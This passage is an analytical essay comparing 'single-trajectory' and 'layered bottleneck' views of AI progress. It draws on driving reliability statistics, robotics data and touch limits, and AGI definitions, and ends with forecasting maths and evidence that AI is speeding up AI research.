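Suppose a car handles each junction correctly 98% of the time, and a trip includes 35 junctions. If the failures are independent, the chance of a trip without a mistake is 0.98³⁵, or about 49%. To complete 99% of such trips without a mistake, the car would have to handle 99.97% of junctions correctly. The success rate at each junction would rise by only about two percentage points, but the failure rate would have to fall by a factor of about 70. That would take about ten years if the distance between failures doubled every 20 months, as METR estimated for Tesla's driver-assistance system.

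Proving that a car is reliable takes a lot of driving as well. If serious crashes happen at a constant rate of λ per mile, the probability of driving n miles without one is:

P(no crashes in n miles) = e^(−λn)

This probability is 5% when λn is about 3, so after n miles without a serious crash, the 95% upper bound on the crash rate is about 3/n. Human drivers in Waymo's cities have 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, so a new system would need to drive about 14 million miles without one to show that it was at least as safe. Driving day and night at 30 miles per hour, 54 cars would cover that distance in about a year.

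GPT-6 Astra's successful run covered 134.7 metres. Taken alone, it puts the upper bound on the model's failure rate at about 36 failures per mile.

The formula also assumes that the test miles resemble future miles. Millions of miles on city streets don't establish a failure rate in closed freeway lanes, and a major software update can make the older miles less informative. Simulation can provide many more miles, but they are useful only if the simulated closed lanes and school buses are realistic enough to cause the same mistakes as real ones.

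This requirement favours the layered view. A much better general-purpose model could reach its first success sooner, but its developer would still have to collect evidence that it was safe.

### A general-purpose model as a backup driver

General-purpose models could also contribute to driving without directly controlling the car. *AutoAgent0* (October 2026) describes a system in which an ordinary driving planner proposes a path and fixed rules check it for problems such as a likely collision. If no proposed path passes, Claude Opus 5 looks at the front camera image and chooses a manoeuvre, such as waiting, going round an obstacle or reversing. Ordinary code turns that choice into a path, which the rules also check. If they reject it, the model receives the reasons and can choose again.

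This arrangement uses the slow model only when the planner is stuck, much as hybrid control does with robots. The researchers tested it on Fail2Drive, a simulated benchmark that pairs ordinary routes with versions containing something unusual. They added one part at a time to a planner called SparseDriveV2:

| System | Routes completed successfully | Collisions per route |
|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 63.4% | 0.445 |
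| With the rule-based check | 60.0% | 0.095 |
| With better detection of objects as well | 74.0% | 0.050 |
| With recovery manoeuvres as well | 83.4% | 0.145 |
| Same, with perfect information about the scene | 90.3% | 0.110 |

The fixed rules, which involve no language model, prevented most of the collisions. But they made the car complete slightly fewer routes, because it could reject a dangerous path without having a better one. The recovery manoeuvres got the car moving again and raised the success rate by more than nine percentage points. They also nearly tripled the number of collisions, because going round an obstacle is riskier than waiting behind it.

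Much of the gain from recovery came from the model's judgement. Choosing manoeuvres at random gave a success rate of 73.0%, slightly worse than having no recovery. A single choice by the model gave 77.0%, and repeated choices without feedback gave 77.3%. Success reached 83.4% only when the model used the reasons for each rejection. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra were better at this than Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model, which more often described objects that weren't there. A stronger general-purpose model therefore improved the driving, as the single-trajectory view predicts.

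Part of the overall improvement came from additional sensing. SparseDriveV2 uses only cameras, while the full system also used lidar and extra detectors that the researchers had trained to find pedestrians and obstacles. BridgeDrive, a planner that already used lidar, improved by much less, from 85.0% to 90.3%. Perfect information about the scene added another seven points for SparseDriveV2, so perception was still limiting the system's performance.

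The model takes seconds to make each decision, which may be acceptable when the car has stopped behind a broken-down lorry but not when it must avoid an imminent collision. The rides also became less comfortable on a second, more realistic benchmark. None of the tests used a real car, and a gain of this size in simulated success rates is weak evidence about events as rare as serious crashes.

### What transfers to driving

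The best evidence for transfer comes from comparing OpenAI's two models in DrivingBench. GPT-5.6 Sol never got past the first turn, while GPT-6 Astra finished the course. Both models used the same agent software, tools and car, and took about the same time to produce a command, so faster answers don't explain the difference. GPT-6 Astra read the course better and acted on its own diagnosis. RoboDojo scores jumped similarly from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra.

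The cause of the improvement is unclear. Ramabadran and colleagues think the models probably had little training on driving, but, as with the robot tests, outsiders can't rule out training on related tasks. With one trial per model, chance could also explain some of the gap.

Waymo's record shows that a usable service requires much more. Its scaling study alone used 447,000 hours of human driving, and its cars have had years of testing on public roads, as well as sensors and safety checks that the Corolla lacked. This is strong evidence that driving has bottlenecks of its own. It isn't evidence that driving data are sufficient by themselves, because Waymo used Gemini to train part of its driving model.

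Waymo's recent failures to stop for school buses could support either view, depending on their cause, which public accounts don't establish. A leading language model can easily explain that drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights. If Waymo's cars passed the buses because they misinterpreted the scene, better general-purpose models might help. If the cars recognised the buses but didn't respond correctly, the planning software and its training need fixing, and better knowledge of traffic law would make little difference.

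Repeated trials would show more clearly whether general progress improves driving. Ramabadran and colleagues plan to run several trials per model on longer and harder courses. If success rates rose from one general-purpose model to the next with the car and software unchanged, that would support the single-trajectory view, especially among models whose developers confirmed adding no driving data. Even a model that finished 100 runs in a row could have a failure rate of 3% per run.

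## The argument that AI systems are layers with separate bottlenecks

Driving is one field with bottlenecks of its own. The layered view extends this to AI in general, with an argument that has three premises:

1. A capable system performs distinct functions, such as perceiving, predicting, planning and moving.
2. Each function needs its own data, feedback or hardware.
3. A gain in one function doesn't remove the limits on another.

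If all three premises are true, progress in AI is several processes rather than one. But some of the researchers whose work best supports these premises don't accept that conclusion.

### Moravec's paradox and the evolutionary explanation

The oldest support for distinct functions comes from Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) recalled that researchers at MIT and Stanford connected cameras and robot arms to their reasoning programs in the early 1970s. Programs for pure reasoning already performed about as well as first-year university students, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks. He concluded that "in an absolute sense, reasoning is much easier than perceiving and acting".

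The explanation was that our ancestors' survival had depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so natural selection had organised large parts of the brain to do those tasks efficiently. Abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old, and people are not very good at it. Moravec estimated that the computers of 1991 were a million times better than people at arithmetic, about equal at chess, and a million times worse at perceiving and moving.

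Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, made the explanation more precise. The human genome holds about 400 megabytes of information, while the brain's connections may hold 100 terabytes, or 250,000 times as much. Evolution therefore can't have stored most skills directly. It could only have improved the brain's structure and learning methods, and would have done so most for skills that are both old and important for survival and reproduction. Erdil predicted that AI would automate mathematics, AI research and software engineering before the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons.

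That order has held up well so far, but this is only weak evidence for the evolutionary explanation. Erdil also considered how much training data each job offers, and the web has far more code than recordings of plumbers at work. Developers also use little compute to train robot models, which would lead to the same order.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that nobody has tested the paradox, and that it may result from which tasks researchers choose to discuss. Suppose there are 100 tasks, with 25 in each combination of easy or hard for people and easy or hard for AI. The two kinds of difficulty are then unrelated. But researchers rarely discuss tasks that are easy for both, such as noughts and crosses, or hard for both, such as predicting share prices. Among the 50 tasks that remain, everything easy for people is hard for AI, and vice versa.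 Narayanan adds that recognising objects in images was a standard example of the paradox until deep learning made AI much better at it around 2012.

Navigation is a further problem for the evolutionary explanation. Moving around without hitting things is one of the oldest animal skills, so it should be among the hardest to automate. Yet Rivière and Denain (2026) found in *Where Autonomy Works*, a survey for Epoch AI, that it was the most mature ability of autonomous robots. Their simpler explanation is that a robot can be 10 centimetres off when it crosses a room, but not when it grasps a glass. A task's tolerance for error may therefore predict its difficulty better than the age of the skill.

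Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, compared growing computer power to water flooding a landscape, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and hand-eye coordination on a mountain peak. In this comparison, the same flood covers all the skills, but at different times, and no skill needs its own kind of progress. Moravec's paradox is therefore compatible with the single-trajectory view.

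In 1991, Moravec thought that a billion calculations per second would be enough for a first generation of general-purpose robots, which would cook gourmet meals from fresh ingredients by about 2010. Ordinary computers passed that speed long ago, but in February 2026 Rivière and Denain found no general-purpose robot that had made a pasta dish or a salad. More computing power was evidently not enough, which supports the layered view better than Moravec's paradox does.

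### LeCun's case for a separate world model

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, bases his case for distinct functions on how planning works. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun (2022) asked how machines could learn to reason and plan as efficiently as people and animals, and proposed a design with six modules. According to slides by LeCun (2023), the perception module estimates the state of the world, the world model predicts future states, the cost module computes "discomfort", and the actor searches for the best sequence of actions. A short-term memory stores past states and their costs, and a configurator sets up the other modules for each task.

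A policy such as π0 goes straight from an observation to a movement. LeCun's system would first try out possible actions in its world model. If s is the state, a is an action and f is the world model, then

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ)

The actor looks for the actions that minimise the total cost of the predicted states:

C(s₁) + C(s₂) + … + C(s_H)

H is the number of steps the planner looks ahead. The advantage of planning is flexibility. A policy that has learned to put plates in the sink may need new demonstrations to put them in a rack, whereas a planner with a good world model needs only a new cost function.

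LeCun's preferred world model is a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. It predicts a compact set of numbers describing the next state instead of every pixel of the next image, so it doesn't have to predict irrelevant details such as reflections in a window. During training, the model may learn to describe every scene with the same numbers, which makes its predictions perfectly accurate only because the answer never changes. *AD-E2E-JEPA* (2026), which applies the method to driving, explains that this collapse makes the representations useless.

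*RoboJEPA* (2026) shows how such a model controls a robot. The system receives an image of the goal, such as a cup on a shelf. It generates many sequences of movements, predicts the result of each, and keeps those whose predicted results are closest to the goal. It then searches among similar sequences, carries out the first movement of the best one, and starts again. Checking every possible sequence would take too long, because ten options at each of five steps already give 100,000 sequences.

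Even this kind of search is slow. According to the survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), V-JEPA 2-AC, a model of this type from Meta, LeCun's former employer, takes about 16 seconds to plan each action, compared with about four minutes when planning with predicted images. *LeWorldModel* (2026) describes a model with only 15 million parameters that plans up to 48 times faster than world models built on large pretrained networks, with competitive results.

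According to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), LeCun has since left Meta to build world models at a new company, AMI, and calls large language models a dead end. But language models can do some planning without a separate world model, as GPT-6 Astra did in the ARC-AGI-3 games.

Later work also suggests that prediction and planning don't need separate parts. *LeWAM* (2026) trains a single model to predict the next state and produce movements, so it can act at once or plan first. *Vision-Predictor-Action* (2026) describes how some researchers build JEPA features into vision-language-action models. Even in LeCun's original design, according to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, errors in one module can be used to adjust the modules before it. Prediction and planning are thus distinct functions, but the same training can improve both.

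### Goldberg's 100,000-year data gap

The second premise doesn't depend on how engineers divide the system. Even a single network needs suitable data for everything it has to do.

Goldberg (2025), in *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, estimated how much robot data is missing. A person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest robot dataset reported at the time, which combined video with the robot's movements, contained about one year of data, which many people and robots had collected in less than a year. At that rate, collecting a robot dataset as large as the vision-language model's training data would take about 100,000 years.

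The calculation assumes a constant rate. If developers collected one year of data in the first year and doubled their annual collection each year after that, the total would pass 100,000 years after 17 years. With a tenfold annual increase, it would take six years. Three months after Goldberg's editorial, Generalist reported 270,000 hours of people handling objects, or about 31 years. Dyna's million hours of human video come to about 114 years. Both collections record people rather than robots, and Goldberg's target is nearly 900 times the size of Dyna's, the larger of the two.

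Nobody knows whether robots need that much data. Robot policies start from models trained on text and images, so they may need far less movement data than a language model needs text. The 100,000-year figure is better evidence of a shortage of robot data than of how long it will take to build a capable robot.

Human video is the most promising answer to the shortage of robot data. Goldberg objects that YouTube has only about 35,000 years of video, and that nobody can reliably extract precise three-dimensional finger movements from it. World models partly avoid the second problem because they can learn how scenes change without measuring finger movements. According to *RoboJEPA*, Meta trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of internet video. After further training on a small amount of robot data, it could move objects toward a goal shown in an image, without having trained on those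 tasks. This shows that video can replace some robot data, but not that it can teach a robot to handle difficult contact.

Simulation can produce unlimited data, and Goldberg accepts that it works well for walking and flying. Handling objects is harder to simulate, because friction and tiny changes in surface shape affect whether a grip holds. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. The company SkildAI nevertheless pretrains its models in large-scale simulations of many types of robot. Rivière and Denain report that its controller can adapt to jammed motors and missing limbs, but this doesn't show that simulated contact is accurate enough for delicate work.

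Robots can also generate data by practising, the method Korniak and colleagues studied. A thousand robots practising 20 hours a day would produce about 830 years of experience in a year, and 100,000 robots would reach Goldberg's figure in about 14 months. However, much of that experience would be repetitive. Amazon already has more than a million robotic units, but most have limited autonomy, and repeatedly moving shelves teaches a robot little about working in a kitchen.

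Goldberg's solution is to put robots to work now by combining learning with conventional engineering. The data they collect while working then improves them and prepares them for related tasks. Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, has collected 22 years of data in four years by sorting more than 100 million packages. Goldberg expects end-to-end learning to win eventually and disputes only how soon. The data gap therefore suggests a long delay rather than permanently separate trajectories.

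### Brooks on touch

Rodney Brooks, whose companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and several factory robots, argues that more data won't improve robot hands if it is the wrong kind. Companies such as Tesla and Figure plan to train humanoid robots on video of people doing tasks. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), Brooks objects that video leaves out touch and force, which hands depend on.

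Brooks starts from the successes of end-to-end learning in speech recognition, image labelling and language models. These systems learned from huge datasets, but engineers first put the data into a suitable form. Speech systems divide sound into frequency bands, image systems look for the same patterns everywhere in a picture, and language models break text into tokens. This preparation built on older technologies for recording and transmitting sound, pictures and writing. There is no comparable technology for recording a touch and playing it back to someone else.

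Human touch also provides a lot of information. A hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. In an experiment by the neuroscientist Roland Johansson, a woman took seven seconds to pick a match from a box and light it. After an anaesthetic numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long.

The experiment shows that touch helps a great deal, but the participant still lit the match. She could sense forces in her muscles and pressure elsewhere in her hand, so the experiment doesn't show what a robot could do with cameras alone. Wang and colleagues' experiment with GPT-6 Astra is more direct evidence for Brooks's view, because the model did far worse at inserting an object when it had no touch data.

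Brooks cites a list of difficult tasks for humanoids by Benjie Holson, a colleague who shares the concern about touch. But within months, robots from Physical Intelligence could turn a key and spread peanut butter using cameras alone. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, Holson said, "I wildly underestimated what's possible with vision-only and simple manipulators". Rivière and Denain, however, put the average success rate on Physical Intelligence's versions of the tasks at about 52%. The robot took about five times as long as a person on the key task, and the company didn't show it opening any other locks. Robots can therefore do some tasks that seem to need touch using only cameras, but not yet reliably.

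The lack of touch data may also be temporary. Brooks describes a device from MIT that attaches a robot hand to a person's glove. The person's fingers move the robot's, and sensors on the robot hand record what it touches. If such devices become cheap and robust, developers could collect touch data as they now collect video. That would take new hardware as well as a better model, as the second premise implies.

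### What a bottleneck is

In the third premise, a part is the bottleneck if improving it by a given proportion would improve the whole more than improving any other part by the same proportion. A production line's output equals that of its slowest machine, so speeding up the others doesn't increase it. When a task's steps are done one after another, the bottleneck is the step that takes the most time, though speeding up the others still shortens the total a little.

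Suppose a fraction p of the total time goes to one kind of work, and that work becomes s times faster. The whole process then speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Under Amdahl's law, named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, the parts of a job that don't get faster limit how much faster the whole job can get. If a robot spends 80 minutes of a 100-minute job computing and 20 minutes moving, a model that runs ten times faster cuts the total to 8 + 20 = 28 minutes, which makes the job about 3.6 times faster. Another tenfold improvement cuts it only to 20.8 minutes, and no model could make the job more than five times faster. Movement still takes 20 minutes, but its share of the total rises from 20% to 71% after the first improvement, so it becomes the bottleneck.

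However, the limit depends heavily on p. In SenseNova's RoboDojo tests, GPT-6 Astra computed for 55 minutes on average to produce at most 76 seconds of movement. By the same formula, faster computing could make those attempts more than 40 times faster. Knowing that a second bottleneck exists is therefore little help in predicting how much progress is possible before it matters.

A stronger objection is that one part can make up for another's weakness. If a gripper succeeds 80% of the time, a robot that notices each failure and tries up to three times succeeds 99.2% of the time, provided the failures are independent. Better perception and planning let the robot recover from most of the gripper's failures without any improvement to the gripper itself. This works only if the robot can try again after a failure, as it can when it drops a towel but not when it breaks an egg.

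The weak-coupling argument about backbones applies the third premise to robots. The premise is true when nothing else can make up for the limiting part, but a system can have several parts without meeting that condition.

### Where robots already work

Rivière and Denain rated 14 robot tasks on a five-step scale in February 2026. That was before GEN-1, Dyna-2 and GR00T 2, so some tasks might now rank higher.

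| Rating | Tasks | Examples of remaining limits |
|---|---|---|
| Production deployment | Picking and placing varied items, working underwater | Limited mobility, two-hour battery |
| Pilot deployment | Carrying a person through a building, delivering food | Small areas or fixed, mapped buildings |
| Validated in the laboratory | Sorting packages, folding laundry, tidying a bedroom | Slow work, mistakes at the first attempt |
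| Significant limits in the laboratory | Connecting cables in a PC, inserting small objects, watering plants, cleaning a kitchen, taking out rubbish | Precision, reliability, unfamiliar objects |
| Early research | Assembling IKEA furniture, cooking simple meals | Tools, varied parts, new recipes |

Robots in commercial use mostly do simple tasks that purpose-built systems already do well. Amazon's Vulcan arm picks and stores items of many shapes in an area without people. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy boxes, but an employee has to bring it to the right place. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that such machines succeed more than 99% of the time. Hydrus, an underwater vehicle for inspecting cables and the seabed, works at depths of up to 300 metres, but its battery lasts two hours, and a better language model would not extend that.

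Rivière and Denain think the main bottleneck for most tasks is transfer, which means handling new objects, places and tasks without much retraining. Warehouse operators can arrange a building around a robot, but a household robot needs to handle new pans without being retrained. This bottleneck supports the layered view less than a weak battery does, because broad pretraining may help to remove it. Physical Intelligence's robots can already tidy rooms and fold laundry in homes absent from their training data. Nobody had reliably shown the same on harder tasks.

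Robots typically take 3 to 10 times as long as people, but Rivière and Denain don't consider speed the main obstacle, because a robot can work 20 hours a day. The longer hours make up for only part of the difference, since a robot can take at most 2.5 times as long as a person and still match an eight-hour shift. But in a home, slow work may not matter if the owner is out.

### Spiegel's argument and the history of learned systems

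An obvious way to overcome separate limits is to join abilities together, as developers do when they add images and movements to a language model. In The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (2025), Benjamin Spiegel, a doctoral student at Brown University, argues that this won't produce human-level general intelligence in the near term. ("AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, and "multimodal" models handle several kinds of data.)

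Spiegel first argues that predicting text doesn't require an understanding of the physical world. A person rejects the sentence "The fridge is in the apple" because they know fridges are bigger than apples. A language model could instead reject it by learning a huge number of rules about which words go together. Researchers have found that a network trained on moves in the board game Othello contains information about the whole board. But the moves in Othello determine the position completely, whereas no description in words fully determines what happens when someone sweeps a floor.

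The second part of the argument is about how the abilities are joined. Developers often train separate networks for text, images and movement, then connect them through shared vectors. But an image can have many correct captions, and a robot can carry out one instruction in many ways. Spiegel argues that the shared vectors leave out important details, which separate output networks have to fill in, so the system may not have one coherent concept of, for example, a cup. It also learns concepts people have already formed rather than how to form new ones.

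GPT-6 Astra's robot results count against a strong version of this argument, since a model trained largely on existing data can use some of its knowledge to pick up objects in unfamiliar settings. The model's difficulty with contact fits Spiegel's emphasis on physical experience better. Spiegel proposes using one perception system for text, images and video, and one action system for writing, handling objects and moving around. This design would have fewer layers than today's models, so the proposal is less favourable to the layered view than Spiegel's criticism is.

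The strongest reply to the layered argument is that learned systems have repeatedly replaced modules that engineers divided by hand. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" that general methods that use more computing power eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. Brooks acknowledges that speech recognition improved radically after researchers abandoned explicit models of speech sounds, and that image labelling did too after they abandoned separate steps for finding edges and shapes.

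Robotics may be going the same way. Rivière and Denain cite a comparison by the Toyota Research Institute, with 1,800 attempts on real robots and 47,000 in simulation. On nearly all the tasks, a pretrained model adapted to the task matched or beat a model trained for that task alone.

This history is a good reason to doubt any fixed list of modules, including LeCun's. It is weaker evidence against the claim that different abilities need different data. Speech recognition still needed recordings of speech after its modules disappeared, and a single network for robots will still need information about movement. Spiegel also points out that researchers had to design the new methods, including the transformer.

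### Which bottlenecks general progress could remove

Giving a robot a much better general-purpose model, without changing its body, sensors or movement data, would remove only some of its bottlenecks.

| Bottleneck | Could a better model remove it? |
|---|---|
| Slow decisions | Yes, if the model is faster or writes programs that react for it |
| Failure to notice mistakes | Largely, if the sensors show that something went wrong |
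| Unfamiliar objects and rooms | Partly, because recognising an object doesn't guarantee a good grip |
| Scarce movement data | Disputed |
| Missing touch sensors | Only where cameras or other sensors provide enough information |
| Batteries, motors and hands | No, not on the same robot |
| Too little evidence of safety | No, because rare failures take many trials to measure |

General progress already seems to be making AI systems better at detecting mistakes. Anthropic reports that newer models are better at recognising when a movement proposed by a trained policy will fail.

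A particular machine's hardware limits are permanent, but later machines may not have them. AI could help engineers design a lighter battery or a more sensitive fingertip, although someone would still have to manufacture it, install it and test how long it lasts. Other limits come from the task. Pasta takes several minutes to cook however quickly the robot computes, and a safety test that requires 14 million miles of driving can't finish until cars have driven that far.

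The scarcity of movement data matters most to the dispute because it affects so many tasks and general progress may or may not relieve it. Researchers could test this by measuring how many demonstrations a robot needs to reach, say, 95% success at a new task as its general-purpose model improves. If the number fell from 1,000 to 100 to 10 over successive models, with the robot and its other training unchanged, general progress would be removing the bottleneck. If it stayed near 1,000, progress in robotics would still depend on collecting that data, however good the models became at mathematics.

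## What each view implies for forecasts of general capability

Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) can differ by years because forecasters define it differently. The two views give similar forecasts if AGI means doing what people can do at a computer, since most of the required abilities have already been improving together. Their forecasts diverge if AGI must also do manual work.

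### Definitions with and without a body

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as an AI that matches the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They start from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists built from a century of factor analysis. They score an AI in ten domains, each worth 10%: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), fixing the domains in advance prevents a system from qualifying by excelling at a favourable subset of them.

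Hendrycks and colleagues leave out movement and touch because they want to measure cognitive ability rather than the quality of motors and sensors. The human theory covers these abilities, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) counts six physical or sensory domains that Hendrycks and colleagues dropped. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) proposes a score that gives sensing and moving half the total weight. An AI with full marks in every cognitive domain and none for sensing and moving would be a complete AGI under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, but would get 50% on this score.

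OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Whether that requires a body depends on how one measures "most". Ho (2025), in *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, estimates that people can do roughly 35% of tasks in the US economy remotely. An AI that did all of those and nothing else would fall short if every task counted equally. It would come closer if tasks were weighted by pay, because remote jobs tend to pay more.

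In September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended a briefing on GPT-6 Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* reports that this was his personal opinion and that he left users to decide whether the model qualifies as AGI. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports uneven scores, with 98% on the hardest tier of a mathematics benchmark but 41% on AutomationBench, a test of professional work, and it includes no results on robot tasks.

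A well-known question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Barnett, 2020), includes a robotics task. It requires a single unified system, rather than a collection of separate specialists, to pass all of its tests. The system must get through a two-hour conversation with judges who try to expose it as a machine, a condition that Manifold, another forecasting site, repeats in its own copy of the question. It must also answer exam questions, solve programming problems and, when connected to a suitable robot, follow written instructions to assemble a large model of a Ferrari.

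### One set of scores, several verdicts

People who agree on the abilities can still disagree about how to combine them. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of August 2025, full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing. It scored 90% in general knowledge, 70% in reasoning, 60% in hearing, 40% each in working memory, memory retrieval and vision, 30% in speed, and zero in storing long-term memories.

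GPT-5's ten scores average 57%, which would put it more than halfway to AGI, but judged by its lowest score, 0%, it would have made no progress. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that an AI with a total of 90% and no long-term memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend reporting all ten scores. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to equal weights for the same reason.

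Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, treats the average and the minimum as two ends of a range:

M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

The scores are s₁ to sₙ, and p determines how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the scores. As p becomes very negative, the result approaches the lowest score. The table shows GPT-5's result under three of these rules, and what each result would be if only its memory storage score rose, from 0% to 30%.

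| Rule | GPT-5 | With 30% for memory storage |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 57% | 60% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 54% |
| Minimum | 0% | 30% |

(Fourati reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5, because the calculation replaces the zero with a tiny positive number.)

The same improvement therefore raises the average by 3 points and the geometric mean by 54, so a forecaster who tracks the geometric mean would report a breakthrough that one who tracks the average would hardly notice.

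The right forecasting rule depends on whether one ability can substitute for another. Hendrycks and colleagues call such substitutions "capability contortions". Their main example is a model that keeps everything in its working memory because it can't store anything for longer, and they expected this to fail on tasks that require days or weeks of accumulated context. But GPT-6 Astra can now save notes and search its earlier work when its working memory fills up, and it completes about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person a working week. This substitute has worked better than they expected, so GPT-5's lowest ability score was too harsh a measure of its prospects. Notes help much less with physical limitations, such as a robot's inability to unscrew a bottle cap.

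### Extrapolating a single measure

On the single-trajectory view, a forecaster can choose one good measure of general ability, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index or METR's time horizon, and extend its trend until it reaches the level that counts as general. For a time horizon that grows exponentially, the calculation is:

waiting time = doubling time × log₂(target horizon / present horizon)

In November 2026 the horizon was about 40 hours and was doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, if AGI requires a horizon of one working month (about 170 hours), it is seven or eight months away. If it requires a working year (2,000 hours), it is about 20 months away. If it requires a whole career (80,000 hours), it is about 40 months away, in early 2030.

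Nobody knows which of these targets is right. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, used to base its forecasts of automated programming on time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say a huge weakness of this method is that they could not determine what horizon would let a company do without its human programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers' work.

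The choice of tasks matters at least as much as the choice of target. Ho cites a calculation by Tamay Besiroglu, who applied the time-horizon method to chess. By that method, computers of the early 1990s would have had a horizon of hours or days, though they could do almost nothing else that takes a person that long. Today's models can do a much wider range of tasks than chess programs, but METR still measures their horizon mainly on software, and its tasks include all the information the model needs.

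Ho gives email as an example of what that leaves out. Most emails take much less than an hour to write, and models have been able to write good ones for years. People still write their own because the model has no information about what they said to a colleague at lunch or which job offers they would consider. A model with a longer time horizon would still lack that information.

### Waiting for the last component

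On the layered view, a forecaster estimates a date for each necessary ability and waits for the latest:

T = max(T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ)

Suppose general capability requires expert reasoning, reliable computer use and manual dexterity, and each has a 50% chance of arriving by 2032. If all three depend on the same progress and arrive together, the chance of having all of them by 2032 is 50%. If they are independent, the chance is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%, so two forecasters who agree on the probability of each ability can still differ by a factor of four on the probability of general capability.

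The two forecasters will also give different dates. If both think each ability's arrival date follows a normal distribution centred on 2032 with a standard deviation of five years, the single-trajectory forecast reaches a 50% chance of having all three in 2032. If the abilities arrive independently, each needs a 79% chance of having arrived before the chance of having all three reaches 50%, which happens in about 2036. The layered forecast is therefore about four years later, even though the forecasters agree about each ability.

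Full independence is too strong an assumption. Developers working on the three abilities use the same kinds of chips, draw on the same investors and borrow one another's methods, so progress in one often coincides with progress in the others. Even if each ability takes separate work, as in Epoch AI's contingent explanation, the dates when they arrive are linked as long as developers keep paying for all of them. Multiplying many probabilities as if they were independent can make almost any outcome look unlikely.

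Whether the abilities arrive independently also matters less when one is far behind. Say reasoning and computer use each have a 95% chance of arriving by 2032, and manual dexterity has a 20% chance. The chance of having all three by then is 20% if their arrival dates are as closely linked as possible and 18% if they are independent. The forecast then depends almost entirely on dexterity, and the two views differ on whether better reasoning would make it arrive sooner.

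### If AI speeds up its own research

Neither calculation allows for a sudden change in the pace of research, which could happen if AI automates AI research. Even if the abilities have separate bottlenecks, as the layered view holds, faster research might remove those bottlenecks in quick succession, so that the abilities arrive close together.

The best evidence that AI has begun to speed up AI development comes from Anthropic. METR spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 reviewing the company's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the results: Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated speed-up ranged from a factor of 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and it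 fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Outsiders can't check much of this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the researchers found most informative.

If AI did double the overall pace, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why with a simple model. Progress comes partly from more training compute and partly from better algorithms. If compute grows as before, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast to double the total. Finding better algorithms in turn takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments:

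speed of algorithmic progress = √(research labour × experimental compute)

Speeding up research two- to threefold requires four to nine times the labour if experimental compute stays the same. Cotra raises the labour requirement to perhaps ten times, because faster research uses up the easiest improvements sooner. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at about 12 times.

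Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, doubts that the labour figure is so high, because Anthropic probably gave its researchers more experimental compute as they became more productive. By Cotra's formula, if that compute had doubled relative to its trend, a 2.5-fold speed-up would need about three times the labour instead of six. Tadepalli also calculates that, with a sevenfold speed-up, Anthropic should be willing to lose 98% of its researchers to keep its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was 40% of headcount, which implies a speed-up of about 1.3-fold. Google DeepMind has caught up with the leaders, although its reported results on research automation look closer to OpenAI's than to Anthropic's.

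AI can also speed up research without being able to do all of it. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. When they had leading agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers.

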